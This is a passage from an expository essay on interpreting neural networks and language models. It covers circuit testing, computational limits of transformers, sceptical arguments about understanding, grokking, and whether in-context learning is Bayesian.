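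If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough to tell two systems apart. D* is zero for the outputs of the bit flip and the cycle of four. He and colleagues give a similar example, in which a recurrent network of four noisy parity units and a simple chain of units produce outputs with identical probabilities after the same delay. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four trials.

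Researchers often test many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report any that clear the threshold, which is risky. In the GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The more careful rule accepted no such claims in 3,600 trials.

Before testing 223 claims about circuits in seven newer language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers also predicted how much work each test would take. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and the work fell within the predicted range for 89% of those. Claims that a few heads are enough took fairly little work, because one successful set proves them. Proving that no pair of heads is enough required ruling out every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. In one family of models, recalling a country's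 capital took exactly two heads in the version with 1.5 billion parameters, and exactly three in both a smaller version and a larger one.

These guarantees cover sampling error, but they don't protect against using prompts that are too similar or drawing stronger conclusions from a successful swap than it supports.

### A microprocessor and a network too large to summarize

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording questioned the methods themselves in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari console, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each transistor in turn, looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and searched the recordings for patterns. Removing certain transistors stopped only one of the games, so a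 careless researcher might have concluded that those transistors were specialized for that game. The analyses found plenty of structure in the data but did not show how the chip processes information, which its engineers already knew.

Finding that three attention heads are enough for a task doesn't explain how they perform it, just as finding a transistor that a chip needs to run Donkey Kong doesn't explain how the chip runs the game. Interchange interventions can go further because they start from a proposed algorithm. For example, a researcher who suspected that a group of transistors stored the number the chip was working on could copy in the group's contents from another run and predict the result. But researchers first have to propose an algorithm, and a trained network has no equivalent of the engineers' account of the chip to check their results against.

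Timothy Lillicrap and Kording raised a different doubt in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about many kinds of objects. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network. The weights may not contain a compact algorithm, in which case it would be better to study how the network learns.

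Whether they are right probably depends on the task. The networks trained on modular addition have a short description, even if researchers disagree about the best one. But no rule yields "Paris" from "France", so any complete description of how a network names capitals has to include the list of them. A language model does both kinds of task and many in between. Pîslar and colleagues describe such mixed cases by assigning different inputs to different algorithms and leaving some inputs without any. They report how many inputs the description covers and how accurately it predicts the swaps. In their experiments, covering more inputs made the predictions less accurate.

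## Using a fact at one level to support or exclude a claim at another

No test of outputs can distinguish a network that flips a bit from one that counts in a cycle of four, but a fact about the network's memory might. If its only memory is one unit that is either on or off, it can't be counting in a cycle of four, because that takes four states. We can exclude the cycle without recording any activations. But a network with room for four states doesn't necessarily count in a cycle of four, since it may use only two of them.

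Facts about the function can exclude an organization too. A network that computes parity for sequences of every length can't be using a finite lookup table or a counter that stops at 15. It could still be flipping a bit or counting in a cycle, so the function alone doesn't determine the organization. It is generally easier to use a fact at one level to exclude a description at another than to identify the correct one, which requires further premises.

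### Predicting errors from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective of language models to predict where the models would go wrong. Their method, taken from cognitive science, is to understand a system through the problems it developed to solve. In their example from biology, Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds each year, does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on stored food. A biologist who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this.

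Language models are trained to predict text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected that, even on tasks with a single right answer, the models would be more accurate when the task is common in Internet text and when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected a probable input to help too, but less.

Bayes' rule helps to show why. Given a coded message m, the probability of a candidate sentence s is proportional to P(m | s) × P(s). The first factor measures how well the coded letters fit the sentence, and the second how likely the sentence is as English. Suppose a model reads the code imperfectly, so that the letters seem to fit the correct but odd string of words 20 times better than a fluent sentence. If the fluent sentence is 1,000 times more probable as English, the model will favour it by 50 to 1. A model that decodes perfectly gives every wrong sentence a fit of zero,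 so the second factor can't change the answer. We can therefore infer from the objective that any errors will lean towards more probable sentences, but not that the model will make errors.

GPT-4's difficulty with counting 29 letters, which Ku and colleagues cite, comes from this research. The pattern held in other tasks. When GPT-4 reversed a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was improbable. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which is over 100 times more common on the Internet than a shift of 12. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse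 yet".

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same tendency in a preview of o1, a newer model than GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to work through problems in writing before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order, but the gap between common and rare versions returned when every word in the list began with the same letter. On acronyms, it was right 100% of the time with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the second letters, which showed a difference in difficulty that was not visible in its accuracy.

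McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis must consider every kind of training a system has had. This is a sensible limit on the original inference, because next-word prediction is one influence on a system's errors and later training can weaken it.

In 2023 they had also drawn a stronger conclusion, that we should view a language model as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems" and not as a solver of math problems. Their results are compatible with a model being both. In their own analogy, the models' errors are like human back pain, which biologists trace partly to our descent from animals that walked on four legs. That descent helps explain the pain without casting doubt on whether people walk upright.

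### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed a way to infer how a system is organized from what it does. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has for a network of a given size. Two systems that solve the same hard task are therefore likely to be organized in similar ways.

A hard task singles out one organization only if the system has no spare capacity, as parity shows. If the task covers strings of every length instead of up to ten digits, only the bit flip survives of the three original candidates. Automata theory also shows that the smallest machine for such a task is unique, apart from the names of its states, so every two-state machine that computes parity is a bit flip. But the cycle of four, which has two more states than it needs, still works.

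Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the principle for networks with many layers. They want to explain why networks trained to recognize images come to resemble the visual parts of the brain. Researchers can approximate the responses of real neurons with weighted sums of a network's units, and the fit tends to be closer for networks that recognize images better.

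Two layers are weakly aligned if weighted sums of one layer's values, plus constants, reproduce the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale. The paper's first theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, their units at the earlier layer must match, provided that the task makes real use of them. A unit that replaces negative values with zero has a bend at zero in its output. Weighted sums can stretch and mix these outputs but can't remove the bend. So if the next layers are still weakly aligned, both networks must have their bends in the same places.

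The share of matching units is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the fewest units with which a network of the same design can solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task can't be done with fewer than 80, at least 80% of its units match. A task is hard in this sense if m is large.

A second theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, their earlier layers also match, except in a vanishingly small set of cases. It assumes that the networks are minimal, roughly meaning that no unit duplicates work that others do. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks and brains are minimal, and whether training leads to the exceptional cases.

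Evidence from small networks is mixed. The XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues trained had much more capacity than they needed, and each allowed many valid explanations. But the number of explanations fell when one network had to learn several logic gates, up to about four, as the contravariance principle would predict.

Futrell and Mahowald use the principle to argue that language models can teach us about how people process language. In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) doubts that it applies to language. He thinks language is hard largely because it consists of very different subproblems, whereas recognizing objects may be one hard problem. He also points out that similar problems often have different solutions. For example, sharks find prey with the help of electrical signals and dolphins with echoes, and a program can calculate Fibonacci numbers by recursion or by iteration.

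The Fibonacci example fits the principle quite well. A program that recalculates every earlier number recursively makes more than a million calls to reach the thirtieth, while the iterative program needs about thirty additions. If we make the task harder by allowing only a thousand steps, only the iterative program can finish. Resnik's other examples are harder to answer. In one, two aliens read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists within a year. He sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours.

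Futrell and Mahowald reply that psychologists have exaggerated the division of language into subproblems, and they cite evidence that people process grammar, meaning and context together. They add that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains were easy to examine. The second point is a good reason to study language models, but it would hold even if their mechanisms were completely different from people's, so it doesn't support the claim that the mechanisms are similar.

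Another commentary, *A promise of LLMs*, raises the difference in training data. A large language model learns from about 30 trillion words and a person from roughly 100 million, or 300,000 times fewer. A child could not use a method that needs trillions of examples. If learning from little data is part of the human task, then people and language models are not solving the same hard problem, and the principle gives no reason to expect similar solutions. The principle can suggest which organization to look for in a language model, but researchers still have to check whether the model has it.

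### Letters that the network never receives

Some facts about the implementation limit which functions a network can compute. One version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converted all text to lower case before splitting it into tokens. "Polish furniture" and "polish furniture" were therefore the same input, and no set of weights could have made the network respond differently to them.

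Counting the letters in "strawberry" is a different kind of case, though it looks similar. Each token in the word reaches the model as an arbitrary number, and you can't tell from the number for "berry" that it contains two r's. But the same tokens always spell the same word, so they determine that it has three r's. A network could learn the spelling of each token from dictionaries, word games and typing errors in its training text, then add up the r's. In 2022, Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald trained probes to predict, from a model's internal code for a token, whether the token contained a given letter. The probes worked well, and generally better for larger models.

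Tokenization prevents a language model from counting letters by inspecting them one by one in the input. Like other awkward task demands, it also makes errors more likely, but it doesn't show that language models can't count letters.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A transformer uses the same number of layers for each token it produces, however long the input is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that, as a result, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0 in a single pass. They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows at most slowly with the length of the input.

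A problem is in TC0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and switches on when enough of them are on. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's input.

Parity is in this class. For n digits, the first layer has n gates, and gate k switches on if at least k of the digits are 1. The second layer has one gate, which adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates, subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, and switches on if the result is above zero. For the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, the first three gates switch on. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the output is 1. This circuit uses no stored bit and doesn't read the digits in order.

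Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that a single digit has less and less influence on a transformer's output as the input gets longer. This is another reason parity is hard for transformers, since changing any one digit changes the parity. But in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity.

Problems in which order matters are harder. Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody calls out a series of rearrangements. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1, which includes all of TC0. If circuits with a fixed number of layers could track them, the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe the classes are different, but nobody has proved it. With three or four cups, the problem is in TC0.

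If the theorists are right, no transformer can track five cups exactly over unlimited lengths in a single pass. This would exclude a normative interpretation on which the network computes that function without error, however much it is trained. But the theorem doesn't give a length at which any particular network must fail. A network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number left, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 rearrangements.

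The distinction between unlimited and limited lengths also matters for claims about grammar. *A promise of LLMs* uses Hahn's results, which concern arbitrarily long inputs, to argue that language models acquire their linguistic abilities without being able to represent hierarchical grammars. People also have trouble with sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that linguists have usually blamed this on limited memory rather than ignorance of the grammar. The same explanation may apply to some failures of neural networks on long inputs.

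Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on tracking the cups. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so the number of calculations it can make in sequence grows with the length of its text. It can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, and then needs only the latest order and the next instruction. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking five cups. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that is also limited by a fixed power of the input length.

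Written steps can also make up for a short context. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) analyses an artificial language in which the symbols of each text are the leaves of a tree. To produce a text of n symbols with exactly the right probabilities, a model without written reasoning needs a context whose length is proportional to n. With a private working memory, it needs storage proportional only to log n, enough to record a symbol and a position for each level of the tree. If every branch splits in two, the tree for a text of 1,024 symbols has ten levels.

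These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also show why a claim about ability must specify which system it describes. "A transformer can't track five cups over unlimited lengths" may be true of a single pass through the network but false of the same network when it can write out intermediate steps.

### How trained models track rearrangements

The limit on layers also helps narrow down how a network might work. A transformer with twelve layers can't follow a hundred rearrangements one after another in a single pass, because it would run out of layers. If it gets the answer right, it must be combining the rearrangements in some other way.

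In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas trained language models to work out the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. They examined the models by probing them and swapping activations between inputs. The models consistently learned one of two algorithms. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements and then combined the results, much as the theory suggests. Others first worked out whether the whole series amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps. With five objects, this excludes 60 of the 120 possible orders, and these models then used a procedure like the first to choose among the rest.

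Models that learned the first algorithm tended to generalize better and learn faster. Li, Guo and Andreas could also push a model toward either algorithm by training it on a different task first. The theory excluded one organization and suggested another, and measurements inside the networks showed which organizations training had produced. But they trained or fine-tuned these models specifically on rearrangements, so a general-purpose model that tracks who is in which room during a story may do it differently.

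### "It only multiplies matrices"

People often deny that a language model has some capacity by describing the model at a lower level, for example by saying that it only multiplies matrices or only predicts the next token. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a lower-level account makes a mental one superfluous only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the lower-level account explains the behaviour better.

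The objection "It only multiplies matrices" fails the first condition because it is true of all three parity networks and so conflicts with none of them. Likewise, neurons firing in a person's brain don't show that the person isn't adding. Someone who thinks matrix multiplication excludes a capacity in a language model needs to explain why neurons firing don't exclude it in people.

By contrast, "it looks up the answer in a table of sequences of up to ten digits" meets both conditions. It conflicts with the claim that the network calculates parity, and it correctly predicts that the network will fail on sequences of eleven or more digits.

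The phrase "only predicts the next token" is less clear, because it can refer to the training objective, the form of the output or how the network produces it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that calling these systems "just autocomplete" confuses the objective with the deployed system. Developers usually train a model further on instructions and human preferences, which changes the same weights. They then connect it to software that can treat its output as a search query or a command and feed back the result. Each step still produces a token, but it no longer has to be the most likely next token in a typical Internet text.

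Even during the first stage of training, the prediction objective doesn't exclude capacities other than prediction. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task. A network may learn to add in order to predict well, or it may memorize common sums, and we can't determine which from the objective alone. Futrell and Mahowald make a similar point about grammar. People learn language from sounds, but it doesn't follow that they can represent only patterns of sound.

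The second condition concerns what an explanation predicts. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that next-token prediction can account for any output after the fact, so it explains very little. Suppose a model passes a Sally-Anne test by predicting that a character who didn't see somebody move an object will look for it in its old location. If the model can work out what other people believe, it should also pass different-looking tests of the same ability. If it relies on superficial patterns, small changes to the test should cause errors. Both possibilities are compatible with the fact that the model predicts tokens.

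The training objective deserves more credit here, because McCoy and colleagues used it to predict errors in advance. But their predictions concern how accuracy varies with probability. A model can have a capacity and still use it less reliably when the answer is improbable text, so the explanation can predict errors correctly without counting against the claim that the model has the capacity.

Some debunking arguments work better because they give a specific alternative source for a specific kind of output. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains why a model can produce such descriptions, and that this competes with the explanation that the model is conscious. A reader who learns where the words came from has less reason to take them as evidence of experience.

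*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) also argues that a language model's reasoning is a feature of the format of its output and not of the system behind it. Writing out steps means applying the same fixed model repeatedly, each time to a slightly longer text. This description is correct, but a computer's processor also repeats one fixed cycle, and its programs can still carry out a proof. The results on tracking cups show that repetition can enable a network to solve problems it couldn't solve in one pass. Separately, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and only interventions on those steps can show whether they were.

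### What Bender and Shanahan argue

The best sceptical arguments identify something that understanding requires and a language model's history lacks, rather than relying on the word "only". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a language model produces text without intending to communicate anything and without representing either the world or what a reader might be thinking. Their reason was that its training data gave it no practice in conveying thoughts to another person. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller had used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that nobody could learn meaning from the form of language alone. On this view, no amount of fluent text counts as evidence of understanding.

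Murray Shanahan made a related case in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When we ask a bare language model who first walked on the Moon, he argued, we are really asking which words are likely to follow in text like its training data. The model may produce "Neil Armstrong", but having beliefs requires being able to check them against the world and revise them, and the bare model does neither. Because this argument concerns what it takes to have any beliefs at all, finding an accurate map or a correct algorithm inside the network wouldn't refute it.

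Grzankowski and colleagues make two replies to arguments of this kind. The first is that the supposedly missing ingredient may be present. A network that predicts what people write could benefit from representing what they want and believe, and training on human preferences may also encourage this. Whether a given network does so is a question about its organization, which researchers can investigate with probes and interventions. Bender and colleagues inferred the answer from the training data, which is no safer than inferring that a network can't handle eleven-digit sequences because it was trained only on ten-digit ones.

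Their second reply is that nobody has established which ingredients are necessary. That question concerns the standard for understanding, so evidence about the network isn't enough to answer it. Shanahan's requirement is at least clear enough to apply both to a bare network and to the larger system that contains it. A language model that can search for new information, run an experiment or use a camera has some way of checking what it has written, even if the bare network inside it has none. His argument therefore counts more against crediting beliefs to the bare network than to the whole system.

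### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In the 1980s, critics of neural networks argued that if a network did have the right higher-level description, its lower-level details would be irrelevant to psychology. This is almost the reverse of the complaint that "it only multiplies matrices".

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn set out the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Symbol systems explain this easily, because they build both sentences from the same parts by the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in the neural networks of the time guaranteed this ability. In their view, a network that could learn one sentence without the other was a bad model of the mind, and one designed to follow the rules for combining symbols merely implemented a symbol system, as transistors implement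 a program.

Neural networks no longer fit the first half of this dilemma so well. Griffiths and colleagues review evidence that large language models can combine ideas in ways they are unlikely to have seen in training, such as writing a proof that there are infinitely many primes in the style of Shakespeare. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. A new architecture alone doesn't produce this ability, even with perfectly systematic training data, but practice on many small tasks that require new combinations seems to help. People also depart from the rules of a symbol system. For example, they are more inclined to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, as language models are.

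David Rumelhart and James McClelland had already faced the charge of mere implementation in 1985. They had proposed a model of memory in which many connections jointly store each experience. Donald Broadbent objected that this was a theory of implementation and so didn't compete with psychological theories, which he placed at Marr's computational level. In *Levels Indeed!*, Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out the level between these two. Their model described how memory represents information and what processes operate on it, so it competed with other theories of representation and process.

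They also questioned whether rules and symbols describe such a network exactly. They compared the traditional theories to Newtonian mechanics, which is a good approximation over a wide range but fails in cases that quantum theory explains. By contrast, as long as a computer's hardware works, an engineer can predict every output from the program and gains nothing by examining the transistors.

This suggests that a network merely implements a rule if the rule predicts everything about its behaviour except breakdowns. By this test, GPT-4 didn't merely implement the cipher's rule, because the rule doesn't involve probability and so can't predict how probability affected GPT-4's answers. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbol systems describe the problems people and language models have to solve, while neural networks better explain how both reach approximate solutions. Much of their evidence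 is behavioural, so it fits more than one internal organization. They acknowledge that researchers need to look inside the networks, and they expect the answer to be somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them.

### Are the levels autonomous?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument assumes that psychologists can study the upper levels without knowing much about the lower ones. Marr is often cited in support of this. He thought researchers would understand an algorithm more easily by studying the problem it solves than the mechanism that runs it.

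Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski objected in *Perspectives on Cognitive Neuroscience* (1988) that facts about the brain can eliminate most of the far too many algorithms it might be using, though they accepted that the same algorithm can run on different hardware. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to respond to others, and people can recognize a picture in about half a second. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded in 1982 that the brain must do this in about a hundred steps, which excludes any algorithm that needs thousands of steps in sequence. The limit on a transformer's layers excludes algorithms in the same way.

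Churchland and Sejnowski also argued that the brain has more than three levels of organization, including molecules, synapses, neurons, networks and larger systems. Someone who studies a network of neurons treats a synapse as part of the implementation, but for a biochemist the synapse has a function of its own, which molecules implement. Which layer counts as the implementation therefore depends on what a researcher is studying, so psychologists can't agree to leave one fixed layer to others.

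Bechtel and Shagrir defend a more limited independence, in which each of Marr's levels provides information that the others don't. In their example, the network that helps to move the eyes counts as an integrator because of the relation between velocity and position outside the brain. But they don't conclude that researchers can study each level in isolation.

This seems closer to Marr's own practice than the strict separation people attribute to him. He discussed the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to switch between two orientations. Part of the explanation is that the flat drawing fits two solid shapes, which is a fact about the problem vision has to solve. Another part is presumably that some network in the brain has two stable states and can flip from one to the other. Neither fact implies the other, and an explanation needs both to account for why people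 see the cube switch.

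## Judging the claim that a system has learned something

A claim that a system has learned something is partly a claim about its history, so no test of the system's present ability can fully establish the claim. If one engineer works out the weights of the three-unit bit flip on paper and types them in, and another gets the same weights by training a network on examples, the two networks have the same outputs and organization, but only the second has learned parity.

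### What "learned" adds to "can"

To claim that a system has learned something is to claim that it changed, that experience caused the change, and that the change brought it closer to some standard. The cause is easy to get wrong, because a score may also go up when somebody repairs the test harness or allows more time per question. The usual check is to repeat the run without the examples, or with their labels shuffled. The standard matters because training on wrong labels also changes a network's weights.

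In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) first defines learning very broadly, as any computational process that uses input data to improve performance. He points out that even a word processor learns in this sense when it changes the font at the user's request. Machine learning is narrower, because it draws on a substantial pool of data and its possible responses vary widely.

"The network learned parity" describes a single event, and Wu warns against inferring from such an event that the network has the capacity to learn. The event may have depended on resources that the system no longer has, such as its training procedure.

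A network with frozen weights may still learn in another way. Suppose a network receives sequences of digits with labels. In some sessions the label is the parity of the sequence, and in others it is the opposite. Before it sees a label, the network can only guess which convention applies, so it gets half its answers right. One labelled example identifies the convention, and the network can then get every answer right. Its weights haven't changed, but its activations now carry one more bit of information. This is in-context learning, and it meets all three conditions.

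Training had already given the network both functions, and the example only determined which one it used. The claim should therefore be that the network learned from the example which convention was in force, not that it learned parity from the example.

### Grokking

A change in either the weights or the activations may consist of acquiring a rule or storing cases. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied the difference by training small transformers to fill in tables for operations such as division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could not use decimal notation.

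The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect on it. Power and colleagues named this delayed improvement "grokking".

At step 10,000, a tester who looked only at the training entries would have seen a nearly perfect score and could not have known whether the network had a rule. The tester also could not have assumed that a rule would appear later. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, networks memorized the training entries but did not generalize within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

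Testing a network on examples kept out of training shows whether it can already apply a rule to new cases, but may not show whether it has begun to acquire one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, investigated this by working out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

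The finished network placed the numbers around five circles and combined their angles, as the Clock does. Each circle had its own frequency, or spacing of the numbers. The network's score for each candidate answer was approximately a weighted sum of the Clock's scores for the five circles, which all peak at the right answer and partly cancel out for other candidates. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any of the five made the scores much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the average penalty by 70%.

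They then took saved copies of the network from earlier in training and measured the penalty when only the five frequencies remained in the scores, and the penalty on the training pairs when those frequencies were missing. A network that relied on stored answers would do badly on the first measure and well on the second, and one that relied on the rule would do the reverse.

| Epochs | Penalty on training pairs | Penalty on other pairs | Penalty with only the five frequencies | Penalty on training pairs without them |
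|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | stays high | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle period the ordinary measures hardly changed, but the network gradually came to rely on the rule for pairs it had already memorized. Its stored answers presumably still interfered with its output on pairs it had never seen. The final improvement came when weight decay, part of the training procedure that pushes all weights towards zero, removed the stored answers. Weight decay favoured the rule because the rule could produce the right answers with smaller weights.

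So at epoch 5,000 the network contained both a rule and stored cases, and there was no simple answer to which it was using. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so nobody could have tracked them during the original run, and the measurements don't predict when a network will grok. The later dispute about the Clock matters less here, because under either algorithm the network calculates the answer from positions on circles instead of looking up stored pairs.

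Long training doesn't guarantee that a network will find a rule. Both groups of researchers saw the delay shrink or disappear with more training data. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required a slightly unusual set-up. Weight decay doesn't explain every case either. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization (a constraint that discourages overfitting), but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run.

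### Bayesian prediction as a standard for in-context learning

A language model given the lines "sea: mer" and "dog: chien", followed by "house:", will probably continue with "maison". A normative interpretation of in-context learning has to specify what a system ought to predict from such examples. A popular answer is that it should follow Bayes' rule. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model learns to do this because each training document has an underlying topic or style. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and it can do the same with a list of examples.

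Drawing balls from an urn makes the standard exact. Suppose we know nothing about an urn that contains red and blue balls, and consider every proportion of red equally likely. We draw a ball, note its colour, put it back, and repeat. After r red balls in n draws, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next ball is red as:

(r + 1)/(n + 2)

After red, red, blue, the probability that the next ball is red is 3/5, or 60%. The order of the draws makes no difference. We also can't learn anything about the urn by imagining further draws. If we imagine a red ball next (probability 60%), our estimate rises to 4/6, and if we imagine a blue one (40%), it falls to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, which is our current estimate. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

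Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used it to test language models. They gave each model a series of random outcomes, let it generate more, and checked whether its predictions drifted. For example, they showed Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 results from a biased coin. When the models generated 25 more results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When the models generated 100, they often fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the setting the paper shows, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian predictions in other settings.

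Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. They warn about a drug company that stops a trial halfway and has a model simulate the remaining patients. If the model's predictions drift as it simulates them, the apparent extra evidence comes from the model rather than the drug.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models break the exact rules, and measure the extra penalty a model incurs compared with a Bayesian predictor. After 256 tosses of a biased coin, the extra penalty for two Qwen2.5 models was about 0.02 and 0.01 bits per prediction. For comparison, guessing the toss of a fair coin incurs a penalty of 1 bit. They first mixed each model's probabilities with 1% of pure guessing, to avoid probabilities near zero. They also show that averaging a model's predictions over different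 orders of the same examples can never raise the expected penalty, so the reduction measures how much the model's sensitivity to order adds to it.

The two results are compatible because a model could be nearly Bayesian when predicting the next item from real data, yet unreliable when continuing for a long time from its own output. Chlon and colleagues tested the former, while Falck and colleagues found their clearest violations in the latter, on coin tosses. After 256 tosses, any sensible method gives nearly the same answer, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with one that predicts the observed frequencies. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictor, and the difference was largest when there were few examples.

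### Why a Bayesian fit doesn't establish Bayesian steps

Suppose a network's predictions match the urn formula perfectly. The network may assign a probability to each of many possible proportions of red, update those probabilities after every draw, and average the proportions, weighted by their probabilities. But it could also count the red balls, add one, and divide by the number of draws plus two. Both procedures give the same predictions, but the second uses no hypotheses about the proportion of red.

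Whether a method counts as Bayesian can depend on whether we describe the function it computes or the steps it follows. Chlon and colleagues list add-one counting among their non-Bayesian baselines. Its steps are not Bayesian, but for coin tosses its predictions are exactly those of a Bayesian who starts by treating every bias as equally likely.

A rough fit to a Bayesian model can still be useful. Ku and colleagues argue that the model helps us understand the system because the differences between them show what an account of the algorithm needs to explain. For example, Bayes' rule can't explain the order effects found by Falck and by Chlon, but the way a transformer encodes token positions might.

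### Familiar tasks or new ones

Making predictions with Bayes' rule requires a prior, meaning the probabilities one starts with. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares two natural choices. The *memorizing* predictor assumes that every new sequence comes from one of the training tasks, while the *generalizing* predictor assumes that it comes from the wider population from which those tasks were drawn.

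Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%. After red, red, blue, the memorizing predictor assigns the first urn nine times the probability of the second, and so gives red an 82% probability on the next draw. The generalizing predictor gives 60%, as before. If 60 of the first 100 balls from a new urn are red, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn and so predicts red with 90% probability, while the generalizing predictor gives 61/102, or about 60%. Both follow Bayes' rule, but only the generalizing predictor has learned anything accurate about the new urn.

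In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this choice in linear regression, where the network has to work out from examples how an output depends on several inputs. They reported that transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor. Above a certain number of training tasks, the transformers behaved more like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works on tasks absent from training.

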